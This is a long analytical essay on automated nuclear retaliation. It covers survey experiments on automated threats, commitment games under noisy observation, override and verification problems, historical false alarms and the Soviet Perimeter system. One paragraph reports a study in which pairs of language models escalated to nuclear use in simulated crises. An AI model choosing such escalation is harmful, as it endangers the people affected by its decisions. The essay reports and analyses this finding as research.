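Of the two explanations, uncertainty seems the better one, once it is separated from Pascal. But the result may not need much explaining, because the estimate of automation's effect is still rough and varies greatly with the measure used. Before either nuclear threat, every MP had read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear use. Compared with that warning, the explicit human-controlled threat raised MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automation added another 0.18, about a third of the combined effect. The automated threat reduced the share of MPs who supported crossing the line by 13.3 percentage points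 compared with the vague warning, and automation accounted for about nine of those points, or two-thirds.

### One scenario and no stakes

Every respondent considered the same crisis, and it is hard to say whether it was a favourable test for automation. People should be readier to defy Putin in this case because Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to Estonia, and because he had made nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out. But Russia had also shown in Ukraine that it would bear enormous losses, and it had once deployed a partly automated launch system. Schwartz and Horowitz consider the test neither too hard nor too easy. That is a fair judgment of the direction of the bias, but it does not show how large the effect would be in another crisis.

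*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths rose. People appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians could also come to support it when the alternative was an attack killing millions. If views on nuclear use depend this much on the alternatives people are shown, the MPs may have reacted partly to seeing both of Putin's threats side by side. Schwartz and Horowitz cite studies showing that giving each person both versions usually produces much the same results as giving each person one, but the difference in design still makes it harder to compare the MPs with the public.

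Respondents also had nothing to lose. They were not deciding whether to send real aircraft towards Estonia, and an individual MP's answer is not a cabinet decision. Experiments can attach real but small consequences to bargaining with a machine. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided points worth money in groups of three. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI, and in mixed groups those players earned about 18 per cent less than the ones labelled human. They also received lower opening offers. People evidently do not defer to a machine merely because it is one, although none of these supposed machines could threaten anybody.

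*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used language models in place of people in simulated crises that included nuclear threats. It describes a "credibility trap", in which two sides that believed each other's threats escalated quickly. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude, the pair with the most credible threats, reached nuclear use on the fourth turn. But two copies of Google's Gemini, whose threats had low credibility, reached it on the first turn, and two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose threats had high credibility, reached it on the sixth. Those three games do not show that credibility speeds up escalation. They are also weak evidence about automated commitment, because each model could change course on every turn.

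*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a cross-national experiment on whether people approve of using such weapons, not on whether they would give way to them. Schwartz and Horowitz's three studies therefore remain the main direct evidence on automated threats. All three avoid one of the largest difficulties, convincing an adversary that the system exists, by having intelligence agencies vouch for it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest in their essay that a reasonable suspicion that such a system exists might be enough. That may be right, but the experiments did not vary how sure respondents could be, so they cannot show how much of the effect would remain if respondents had doubts.

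### The price to the threatening state

Three of the six hypotheses were about disadvantages for Russia, and the results supported none of them. In the first study, people who read the automated threat did not feel significantly more threatened than those who read the human-controlled one. They also were not more supportive of military spending or more opposed to nuclear disarmament. The MPs did not answer these questions.

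This suggests that a government could gain some credibility by automating its threat without provoking the target into arming itself any further, but Schwartz and Horowitz warn that the explicit human-controlled threat had already made people feel highly threatened and left few in favour of disarmament, so there was little room for automation to add anything. In their preprint, an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or human-controlled, made people feel more threatened, more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to disarm than Putin's vague warning did. A leader who has already threatened nuclear war explicitly may therefore lose little more in foreign public opinion by automating the threat. But automating it would provoke the whole reaction if the leader had only hinted at nuclear war before, which Schwartz and Horowitz think is more likely because leaders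 usually avoid explicit threats.

The survey also could not measure the harm to Russia if the system misfired, or how other governments might respond. Schwartz and Horowitz propose that states announce in advance that they will sanction any country they discover building an automated launch system. They expect any formal agreement against automated launch to be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to verify, so the sanctions would have to rely on intelligence about the system.

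## Can an adversary know that the software will fire and cannot be stopped?

The machine in the basic game deters because the attacker knows that it exists and that nobody can stop it. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, trace both conditions to Schelling, who held that a commitment must be irreversible and reliably communicated to the rival. A burned bridge meets both conditions, since the enemy can see the gap and the army has no time to rebuild. Software meets them poorly, because nobody can see from outside what a program will do and its owner can replace it in minutes.

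### A setting inside the machine

The same armed drone can attack under remote control or on its own computer's decision, depending only on its control software. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) considers a ban on autonomous weapons, under which a cheating government would want to hide the autonomous mode. He concludes that inspectors could almost never confirm in advance that a drone lacks this mode. Armed forces would find an inspection of their code much too intrusive, and even if they allowed it, they could upload a different version soon afterwards.

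A government that threatens automatic retaliation has the reverse problem of showing that the automatic mode is on. Inspectors who find it on cannot know that it will still be on hours later. Altmann proposes verifying a ban after the fact, using tamper-evident records of who ordered each strike. Such records do not help a deterrent, which has to convince the adversary before any strike.

Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) considers how the speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over them affect deterrence. It also stresses that the weapons' capabilities are uncertain and their programming is opaque. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the article when they concede that doubt about whether a system is on could weaken a nuclear threat. But according to Grauer's *Article Review 137* (2020), Horowitz also argued that a state tempted to strike first might hesitate because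 it did not know how the enemy had programmed its weapons to respond. Opacity may therefore make an adversary more cautious in general but less likely to believe a particular threat.

### What a little noise does to a commitment

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that moving first gives no advantage if the other player observes that move with even slight noise. His reasoning applies to the basic game with one change. Suppose the machine lowers its owner's payoff by 1, through expense and accident risk, and the attacker must rely on an intelligence report that is right 99 per cent of the time.

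If the attacker is sure that the defender has installed the machine, it will dismiss a report of no machine as one of the rare errors and will not attack. But then the defender can save 1 by not installing the machine. The attacker can work this out, so it cannot be sure that the machine is there. If each side must settle on a single course of action, the only equilibrium is that the defender builds nothing and the attacker attacks, dismissing any report of a machine as an error. The defender loses 10, whereas with perfect observation it would have lost only 1, the cost of the machine.

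Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this result depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. If players can use them, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to full commitment. In the version above, the defender then installs the machine about 91 per cent of the time. The attacker does not attack when the report indicates a machine, and attacks about 11 per cent of the time when it indicates none. The defender's average loss is about 1.1, barely more than with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger showed more generally in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996) that, in almost all games of this type, a little noise leaves at least one equilibrium outcome of the noiseless game nearly unchanged.

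The better equilibrium survives only if the noise is small. In this version of the basic game, it disappears once reports are wrong more than about 8 per cent of the time, because an attacker misled by a report sets off the machine and the defender loses 100. Bagwell's own example tolerates more noise. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculates that commitment can survive there as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time.

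Huck and Müller tested the competing predictions on students. At each noise level, 20 pairs played five rounds with changing partners. From the first round to the last, the number of first movers who chose the commitment move rose from 13 to 19 with 1 per cent noise, and from 7 to 14 with 10 per cent noise. Experienced players therefore did not behave as Bagwell predicted. But a government facing a new kind of machine would be more like the students in the first round, when most first movers with 10 per cent noise did not try to commit.

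Commitment can lose its value when observation is costly, just as it can when observation is noisy. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if the second player must pay even a little to observe the first move, fully rational players reach the same outcome as if the move could not be observed. An attacker who is already certain what the defender will do has no reason to pay to check, and a defender who expects no check has no reason to build the system. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that such certainty is rare. If the observer has any doubt about what the first player will do, looking is worth something, and commitment can keep its value. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found a case in which mixed strategies do not preserve the value of commitment, but it involves a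 supplier who sets the price of something the first player must buy.

Rival governments are seldom certain about each other, and they already pay for intelligence services, so small accidental errors in the evidence should not ruin an automated threat. But an adversary convinced that no sane government would build the machine can still explain away the evidence for it, as the attacker does in Bagwell's equilibrium. The errors in these models are also accidental, whereas a government without a machine can forge evidence that it has one.

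### Proofs and what they give away

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could support its claim with a test, a public statement or a private message to the adversary. A test can show that the sensors, software and launchers work together, but not that the owner will leave the system on in a crisis or that nobody had a hand on a switch during the test. A test also lets the adversary record what the system responds to and how quickly.

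A public statement reveals less. It relies on audience costs, which Schwartz and Horowitz note exist to some extent even in autocracies. But the audience cannot see the software, and would probably discover a false claim only after an attack had gone unanswered, when many people might be relieved. The government could also blame a malfunction for the failure to fire. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines a similar excuse after a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish military jet. Moscow says the autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check.

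Private messages can also add credibility, according to research that Schwartz and Horowitz cite. These messages can include technical details that a government would not publish, but the recipient could use those details to plan an attack. A government also risks less by lying in private, because fewer people can catch the lie.

An adversary may put more trust in secrets its own spies have stolen. Schwartz and Horowitz assumed this kind of proof in their surveys. But a leak is convincing only if it looks unintended, and a rival will suspect that the owner planted it. Real penetration is dangerous for the owner, because a spy who can confirm that the system is running may also be able to sabotage it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) warns that adversaries or third parties might hack early-warning algorithms or feed them false signals.

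The code itself would be the most direct evidence and the riskiest to reveal. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one. He also cites the philosopher Michal Klincewicz's argument that software complex enough for a chaotic battlefield will contain flaws that hackers can exploit. A short rule, such as launching after five nuclear explosions on home soil, is easy to check, but an enemy can avoid triggering it by stopping at four. A system that has learned its rule from data may be harder to exploit, but an adversary could not tell from its code exactly when it would fire. Theoretical work on programs that read each other's code assumes that the program each side reads is the one that will run, but Altmann thinks inspectors could not establish this.

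A deterring state has one advantage over a state cheating on a treaty, in that it wants people to see the weapon. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes Horowitz as saying that limits on such weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques". A deterring state could go beyond those techniques by inviting permanent inspectors or sealing the hardware. But inspectors who could guarantee that nobody had touched the software would also learn where the machine was and how it worked, and that information would help an enemy plan a first strike.

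Adversaries are likely to judge a claim of automation partly by how plausible it is. Schwartz and Horowitz expect them to consider the stakes, the country's technical ability and its leader's appetite for risk. Horowitz argues that states with less confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI. If so, such a claim is easier to believe from a country with a few exposed missiles than from one with submarines at sea.

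### Removing the off switch

Even if a government could prove that its machine was on, it would still have to prove that it could not turn the machine off, and most governments would want to keep that ability. A known override brings back the original problem, because the government would cancel the retaliation after an attack. It could instead hide the override, delay its effect or cut the weapon's communications.

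| Arrangement | Can the owner stop a false alarm? | Can the owner keep a ceasefire? | What might the adversary doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known override | Yes, if there is time | Yes | That the owner would let the machine fire |
| Hidden override | Yes, if there is time | Yes, but using it may reveal it | That there is no override |
| Delayed override | Not if the machine fires before the delay ends | Only after the delay | That the delay has no shortcut |
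| Severed link | No | Only after restoring contact or destroying the weapons | That no other link exists |

A hidden override looks like the best choice for the owner. As with an unreliable veto, a modest chance that the machine will fire should be enough to deter an attack, and if the attack comes anyway, the defender can cancel and lose only 10. For that reason, any rival should expect a hidden override. The more firmly an adversary believes there is no override, the more the owner gains by secretly adding one, which is the same kind of temptation that undid commitment in Bagwell's equilibrium. The engineers and operators would also have to keep the secret.

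A delayed override would work like the time lock on a bank vault. If switching off the machine took three days, the owner could still retire it in peacetime, but could not cancel its response to an attack that was over in an hour. A slow attack, such as a siege, would leave time to cancel. The delay would also prevent the owner from stopping a response to a false alarm.

Cutting the communications link is the most drastic choice. Leys imagines American weapons stationed in South Korea and programmed to strike the North if enough of its troops cross the border. He writes that the weapons would have to cut all contact with American commanders when the program triggers the strike, to convince South Korea that Washington would not call them off. He warns that a glitch or a large military exercise could set them off. Straub's (2016) *Consideration of the use of autonomous, non-recallable unmanned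 vehicles and programs* extends the idea to software weapons and compares their deterrent effect with that of mutual assured destruction.

An adversary may find it easier to believe that a weapon's communications link has been cut than that the weapon has no off switch, because armed forces have ordinary reasons to operate without a link. An enemy may jam or destroy communications, and a weapon that receives no messages is harder to hack. But if the software is supposed to cut the link, the adversary has to trust that it will. A weapon built without a receiver would be better evidence, at least to someone who could examine it.

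### Promising not to fire

Coercion also requires an assurance, a believable promise not to strike a target that complies. Leys shows how an autonomous weapon could break that promise in an imagined war between the United States and China. After an autonomous American aircraft attacks an autonomous Chinese air-defence system, the two countries destroy much of each other's satellite communications and command networks in the Pacific. Before losing those networks, the United States sends out a handful of stealthy submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. Two weeks later, the United Nations brokers a ceasefire. A submersible that is out of contact then sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit that they cannot call the submersibles off until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

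Leys compares the submersibles with the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting long after the Second World War. Those soldiers were essentially harmless, so Japan could still make a credible promise of peace. A government with effective weapons that it cannot recall may be unable to make such a promise.

The submersibles' orders tell them to attack Chinese warships whatever China does, so they are not a good example of a deterrent. The United States could also have set the orders to expire after ten days. But if China knew the expiry date, its navy could wait until then, and if it did not know, the date would reassure nobody. Compellence is harder. A machine meant to deter must hold fire while nothing happens, but one meant to compel must also recognise that the enemy has complied and then stop. With no link to its owner, it would have to detect a withdrawal or a ceasefire with its own sensors.

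A threat can still deter when the assurance is weak, because holding back may be safer than attacking. But if the machine has a 30 per cent chance of striking a state that holds back, that state would prefer any third option with a lower expected loss, including a raid to disable the machine.

### Would a bluff do?

If an adversary cannot see how the owner has set the software, a machine that is switched off might deter as well as one that is on. When deterrence fails in the basic game, a bluffing defender loses 10 instead of 100, so a bluff could fail ten times as often as a real machine without a greater average loss. A machine that is switched off also cannot start a war through a false alarm.

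The most convincing bluff would use real equipment. A government could build the sensors and launchers, test them in automatic mode, let foreign spies find out, and then leave a person in charge. The spending would not prove that the machine was on, because a bluffer would spend the same amount. An adversary should suspect that a prudent owner had left it off, but in the basic game it would still be deterred if it put the chance that the machine was on above 1 in 11.

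That threshold is low because the attacker has little to gain. If the prize were worth 50 to it instead of 10, the chance would have to exceed one in three. Answers to the first public survey suggest that real people may also be harder to frighten than the arithmetic implies.

A government could also make no claim at all. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to US ambiguity about defending Taiwan, and suggest that it would create some fear of automation with less damage to the government's reputation and less risk of escalation than an announcement. Some of that fear may already exist. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Horowitz, but a rival would struggle to verify those promises for the same reason that it would struggle to verify a threat.

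Ambiguity is much more dangerous if the machine is real, because an adversary that does not know it exists, or what sets it off, may trigger it by accident. A government that has automated nothing can be vague about the trigger without this risk. Secrecy also limits what a system such as Perimeter can deter.

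## Can a machine always retaliate when it should and never when it should not?

An automatic deterrent has to fire after every real attack and at no other time. Nuclear commanders have long struggled with a similar problem, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. A country wants its nuclear weapons always to work when its leaders order their use, and never to go off by accident or without authority. In his testimony to the US Senate, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) explains that an enemy who thinks a first strike could disable the arsenal has a reason to strike early in a crisis. But a single mistaken detonation might start a nuclear war, and measures that reduce one of these dangers tend to increase the other.

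### Locks, codes and people

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. It stops a thief or a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal crew that cannot get the code because the capital has been destroyed. The codes that prove an order is genuine have the same drawback. A two-person rule prevents either officer from launching alone, but it also lets either one block a valid order. Suppose each officer has a 1 per cent chance of launching wrongly and a 95 per cent chance of obeying a valid order. If they decide independently, the pair has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching wrongly, but its chance of obeying falls to about 90 per cent.

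Predelegation, which American presidents used during the Cold War, favours "always" over "never". Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that a commander who may have to act after losing contact with the president cannot depend on codes that someone else holds. Such a commander can therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain. They add a third demand, civilian control, which predelegation also weakens.

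Automatic retaliation is predelegation to a machine. The machine needs everything required to issue a valid order, so anyone who can deceive or tamper with it may be able to start a war. Automation removes some human dangers, since a program will not launch out of anger or refuse a valid order out of horror, but it also removes the person who might notice that a valid-looking order makes no sense.

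A Soviet malfunction in the mid-1970s shows the value of keeping people in the chain of command. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces received an automatic order to go on combat alert. One obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. The order was to get ready, not to launch, but thirty copies of the same program would probably all have obeyed it. Feaver told the Senate that engineers could have taken humans out of the launch sequence decades ago, and that every generation of strategic leaders had understood this would be "foolhardy in the extreme".

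### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate sensor produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but has a 1 in 100 chance each year of raising a false alarm. Over 100,000 years, the sensor would detect about 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real.

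If the machine fires only when two independent sensors agree, the sensors would jointly raise about 10 false alarms in those 100,000 years and detect 98 of the 100 attacks. About 91 per cent of joint alarms would then be real, but the machine would miss one more attack.

| Condition for firing | Share of attacks detected | Yearly chance of a false alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
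| One sensor | 99% | 1 in 100 | 9% |
| Either of two independent sensors | 99.99% | About 1 in 50 | 5% |
| Both of two independent sensors | 98% | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Both, but a tenth of false alarms come from a shared fault | 98% | About 1 in 925 | 48% |
| Both, but all false alarms come from shared faults | 98% | 1 in 100 | 9% |

A shared fault might be bad data on a common communications line or the same error in both sensors' software. If shared faults cause a tenth of each sensor's false alarms, a joint alarm is about as likely to be false as real. If they cause all of them, the second sensor prevents no false alarms and makes the machine miss more attacks.

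These figures treat each year as a single trial. In practice, two unrelated false alarms would coincide only if they happened within minutes of each other, which is extremely unlikely. Shared faults would therefore cause almost all joint false alarms, and adding more sensors of the same kind would not help much.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If the chance of attack rose to 1 in 10 in a very tense year, an alarm from the single sensor would be real about 92 per cent of the time. An officer who follows the news can roughly adjust for this, unlike a machine with a fixed trigger.

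### How many mistakes are tolerable?

The tolerable error rate depends on how many attacks the machine prevents. In the basic game, the defender loses 10 from an unanswered attack and 100 from a war. Suppose a machine cuts the yearly chance of attack from 20 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Without the machine, attacks go unanswered and the defender's expected loss is 2 a year. With it, every remaining attack leads to war, and the expected loss from attacks is 0.5 a year, which is 1.5 lower. Each mistaken launch also loses the defender 100, so the machine reduces the total expected loss only if its yearly chance of firing in error is below about 1.5 per cent.

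The general formula for this limit is *aL*/*W* − *b*, where *a* is the yearly chance of attack without the machine, *b* is the yearly chance of attack with it, *L* is the loss from an unanswered attack and *W* is the loss from war. Modest changes to these numbers can reduce the limit to zero.

| Change to the example | Highest tolerable yearly chance of firing in error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
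| An unanswered attack costs 20 | 3.5% |
| The chance of attack without the machine is 10% | 0.5% |
| The chance of attack without the machine is 5% | Zero |
| The machine cuts the chance of attack only to 1.5% | 0.5% |
| War costs 200 | 0.5% |
| War costs 1,000 | Not worth having even if it never errs |

The starting figure of 20 per cent a year is very high, since it implies an 89 per cent chance of being attacked at least once in ten years. For a country whose yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, the limit is 1 in 10,000 even if the machine deters every attack. Automatic retaliation therefore makes sense, if at all, only for a state that expects to be attacked soon.

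Even at the limit of 1.5 per cent a year, a machine would have about a 36 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake within thirty years. Its owner also could not easily confirm that it met the limit, because it would take about 200 years without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1.5 per cent.

The better a machine deters attack, the more likely it is that any launch will be a mistake, because a smaller share of its alarms will be real. With a 20 per cent yearly chance of attack, about 96 per cent of the single sensor's alarms would be real. If deterrence cut that chance to 0.5 per cent, only a third would be.

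### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

American records from 1979 and 1980 give some idea of how often ambiguous signals occur. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences that duty officers held to assess warning data. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 reached the next level, the threat assessment conference. The causes were a decaying rocket body in orbit, simulated data, a Soviet training launch and a faulty computer chip. None reached the final level, which would have brought in the president.

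Four alarms in eighteen months is nearly 180 times the break-even rate. The comparison is harsh because officers could call these conferences freely, knowing that calling one would not launch any weapons. A retaliation machine would need a much stricter trigger, which would also miss more real attacks.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter of the alarm of 9 November 1979. Simulated data from a test scenario had entered the live warning display at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the data was false. But the warning satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack, and some of their data went directly to other command posts, where officers noticed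 the discrepancies within a minute. Brown wrote that they had judged the attack false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the false warning appeared at four command centres, so it did not look like a local glitch. All four displays shared the same fault, and a second sensor does not help when it shares the fault of the first. A machine that counted the displays as four confirmations would have been badly wrong. NORAD's commander, General Hartinger (1980), later reported that investigators had been unable to reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

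The chip failed on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, saw two submarine-launched missiles on its display and, eighteen seconds later, more. It sent its bomber crews to start their engines.

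Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The error recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to trace it.

GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in 1985 that the chip cost 46 cents and that the repairs and improved testing cost more than $16 million. GAO also said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater insist that the country was nowhere near launching a nuclear war, because starting the bombers' engines did not commit anyone to an attack. They are right about the danger in a system where people still had several decisions to make, but an automatic system acting on the same data might have had no later stage at which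 to stop.

In 1979 and 1980, people mostly compared NORAD's data with the sensors. A computer can also do this, but its designers would have had to anticipate the need. In 1980 NORAD could not even see what it was transmitting to the other command posts, and it added a display for this only after the false alarm.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 is a harder case for automation because the error was in the satellite system. Podvig writes that the new satellite network indicated one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew checked their equipment and software and found no malfunction. But they could not confirm the launches in the satellites' visual images, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles,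 and that the network was too new to trust. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Podvig thinks people have somewhat exaggerated the danger. The alarm had probably already reached the General Staff automatically, as earlier ones had, and he thinks officers there would probably have recognised it as false. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which allowed a launch order to pass through the system, and then waited for confirmation of an attack. Podvig's view is more convincing because it accounts for the steps between an alarm and a launch. But a machine that fired on satellite warning would skip those steps.

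### Would a better machine make fewer mistakes than people?

People also make dangerous mistakes. In January 1978, according to Podvig, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its computer in training mode for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. Command centres as high as the General Staff were warned of a Chinese missile attack, and officers cancelled the alarm only seven minutes before the supposed impact. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the former defence secretary Robert Gates on the night Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling the president when he learned the alarm was false. The Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

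Engineers can also design sensors to avoid known errors. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight reflected from clouds or the ground can look like the heat of a missile's exhaust. Soviet satellites therefore watched American missile fields at a shallow angle, from which a rising missile would appear against black space. From that angle, they could not see the first minute or so of its flight. The Soviet Union later added satellites in different orbits, partly because two sets with different views were much less likely to mistake sunlight for missiles at the same time.

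Horowitz accepts that better AI could make some nuclear systems safer. He also describes "trust gaps", periods in which a technology works better than its users believe. During such a gap, a machine might be right more often than the people who overrule it.

Better sensors, however, would also help a system in which people decide. They support removing those people only if human judgment adds more errors than it catches. The false warnings suggest that human judgment mostly catches errors. No real attack has happened, so there is little evidence about whether people would recognise one in time.

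The same lack of real attacks makes a warning algorithm difficult to train. Developers would have to use simulations, which depend on intelligence about enemy weapons. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) warns that a system trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Testing could show that the algorithm handles simulated attacks well, but it could not show that the simulations are accurate.

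Deliberate deception is a different problem because it doesn't occur at a steady rate that engineers can measure. Falcone and colleagues distinguish two kinds of spoofing. A nuclear power might hide real missiles from an enemy's sensors to help a first strike succeed. A weaker state or a terrorist group might create false missiles to provoke a war between others. If nobody checks the machine, deceiving its sensors or software would be enough to provoke that war.

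Keeping a person in the loop does not fully solve these problems, because people tend to trust a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it, a tendency called automation bias. Falcone and colleagues explain that a warning system will correctly report "no attack" again and again, so operators may come to think it more accurate than it is. If the yearly chance of attack were 1 in 1,000, a broken screen that always read "no attack" would be right in 99.9 per cent of years. The danger is greater if operators see only the algorithm's conclusion and not the radar or satellite data behind it.

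Petrov distrusted the satellites, which protected him from automation bias. Operators of a more reliable system would lose that protection before its alarms deserved full trust. If engineers cut the single sensor's false alarms from one in 100 years to one in 1,000 years, an alarm would still be false about half the time. Automation bias is therefore a good reason to train operators to be sceptical and to show them the underlying data, but a poor reason to remove the operators, since a machine acting alone would act on every false alarm.

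### Waiting for the explosions

Much of the pressure to decide quickly comes from plans to launch missiles before the enemy's missiles can destroy them. The United States adopted this option, called launch under attack, in 1979. Falcone and colleagues put the time available to the president and the warning system at about 30 minutes, of which the launch itself takes at least five. In a Carnegie Endowment article (2019), the retired American admiral James Winnefeld argued that the hurry could make a president ignore a real attack or respond to a false one. He proposed a delayed response, which he called "decide under attack".

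In Falcone and colleagues' version of the idea, the president could respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the strike. If the attack was real and the president died or lost contact, the forces would still carry out the strike. The delay would give other sensors time to report, or the enemy's weapons time to land, and a nuclear explosion is much stronger evidence of an attack than a satellite signal.

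The Soviet Union had long relied on a similar delay. Podvig explains that its procedures normally required nuclear explosions to be detected on Soviet territory before a launch order, and that the same condition applied to Perimeter. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Such a force can always retaliate because enough of it survives, so it doesn't need to act on the first warning.

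Falcone and colleagues admit that an enemy could fake an attack, wait for the president to order a delayed strike and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. They reply that other channels should still work, since there would have been no real attack to destroy them.

A delayed order can preserve a government's ability to retaliate, but it does not bind the government to do so, because a president who survives a real attack can still cancel it. A government that wants to bind itself could instead build an automatic system that waits for explosions, like Kahn's Doomsday Machine. If its detectors worked, such a system would not have fired in 1979, 1980 or 1983. It could still mistake an accident or a terrorist bomb for an attack, whereas Soviet leaders, according to Podvig, might have chosen not to retaliate for a single detonation. Kahn's threshold of five explosions reduces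 the risk of such a mistake.

Waiting also requires weapons and communications that can survive the first strike. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American land-based missiles survive, and American submarines at sea add to that number. A country with a few exposed missiles might have nothing left to fire by the time it was certain.

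## Did the Soviet Union build an automatic retaliation system?

A government that waits for nuclear explosions before it retaliates may be killed before it can give the order. Soviet planners feared a decapitation strike, which would kill the leadership and cut its links to the missile forces. In the 1970s they began work on a backup system called Perimeter, which entered service in January 1985. Most of the evidence suggests that Perimeter was not like the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, although Western writers often make that comparison and call the system Dead Hand. One senior Soviet officer, however, described something very close to the film's machine.

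### How Perimeter worked

The fullest descriptions come from Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, and from *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of his earlier book. Other accounts go back to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system. Put together, they give this sequence:

1. The supreme commander issues the preliminary command, which readies the network to carry a launch order. Probably at the same time, he authorises the command posts to retaliate without him.
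2. Sensors check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring seismic shocks, radiation and air pressure.
3. The equipment checks whether the command post can still reach the leadership. If it can, the officers there wait for orders.
4. If the sensors have registered explosions and the link is dead, authority to launch passes to the duty officers in a protected bunker.
5. On their order, command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Surviving missiles in silos launch on this signal, without any action by their crews.

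The command rockets carried radio equipment instead of warheads. The first were converted silo missiles, and mobile versions followed. Later versions could also transmit to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

The accounts differ over when the leadership would switch the system on. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, which draws on an article by Nicholas Thompson in *Wired*, reports that officials would activate Yarynich's system in a crisis. Podvig writes that the preliminary command would normally come only after the early-warning system had detected missiles. The timing matters because an accident can do harm only while the system is on, which might be a month if officials activate it in a crisis but about half an hour if they wait until missiles are detected.

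Writers also differ over what the name "Perimeter" covers. Podvig uses it only for the command rockets and their communications, which he treats as one of several backup channels, and he counts the sensors and bunkers as part of the wider command system. Most other writers use "Perimeter" or "Dead Hand" for all of these parts together, so two people can agree about how every part works and still disagree about whether "Perimeter" is automatic.

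The more serious disagreement is over the role of the officers in the bunker. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, recounts that the American nuclear expert Bruce Blair first made the system public, with Yarynich as his source. Missiles would respond to the command rockets automatically, but Yarynich later stressed that the officers made the final decision. The journalist David Hoffman reached the same conclusion in *The Dead Hand* (2009), but his book also relies heavily on Yarynich, so the three men's accounts are not independent.

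### The automatic designs

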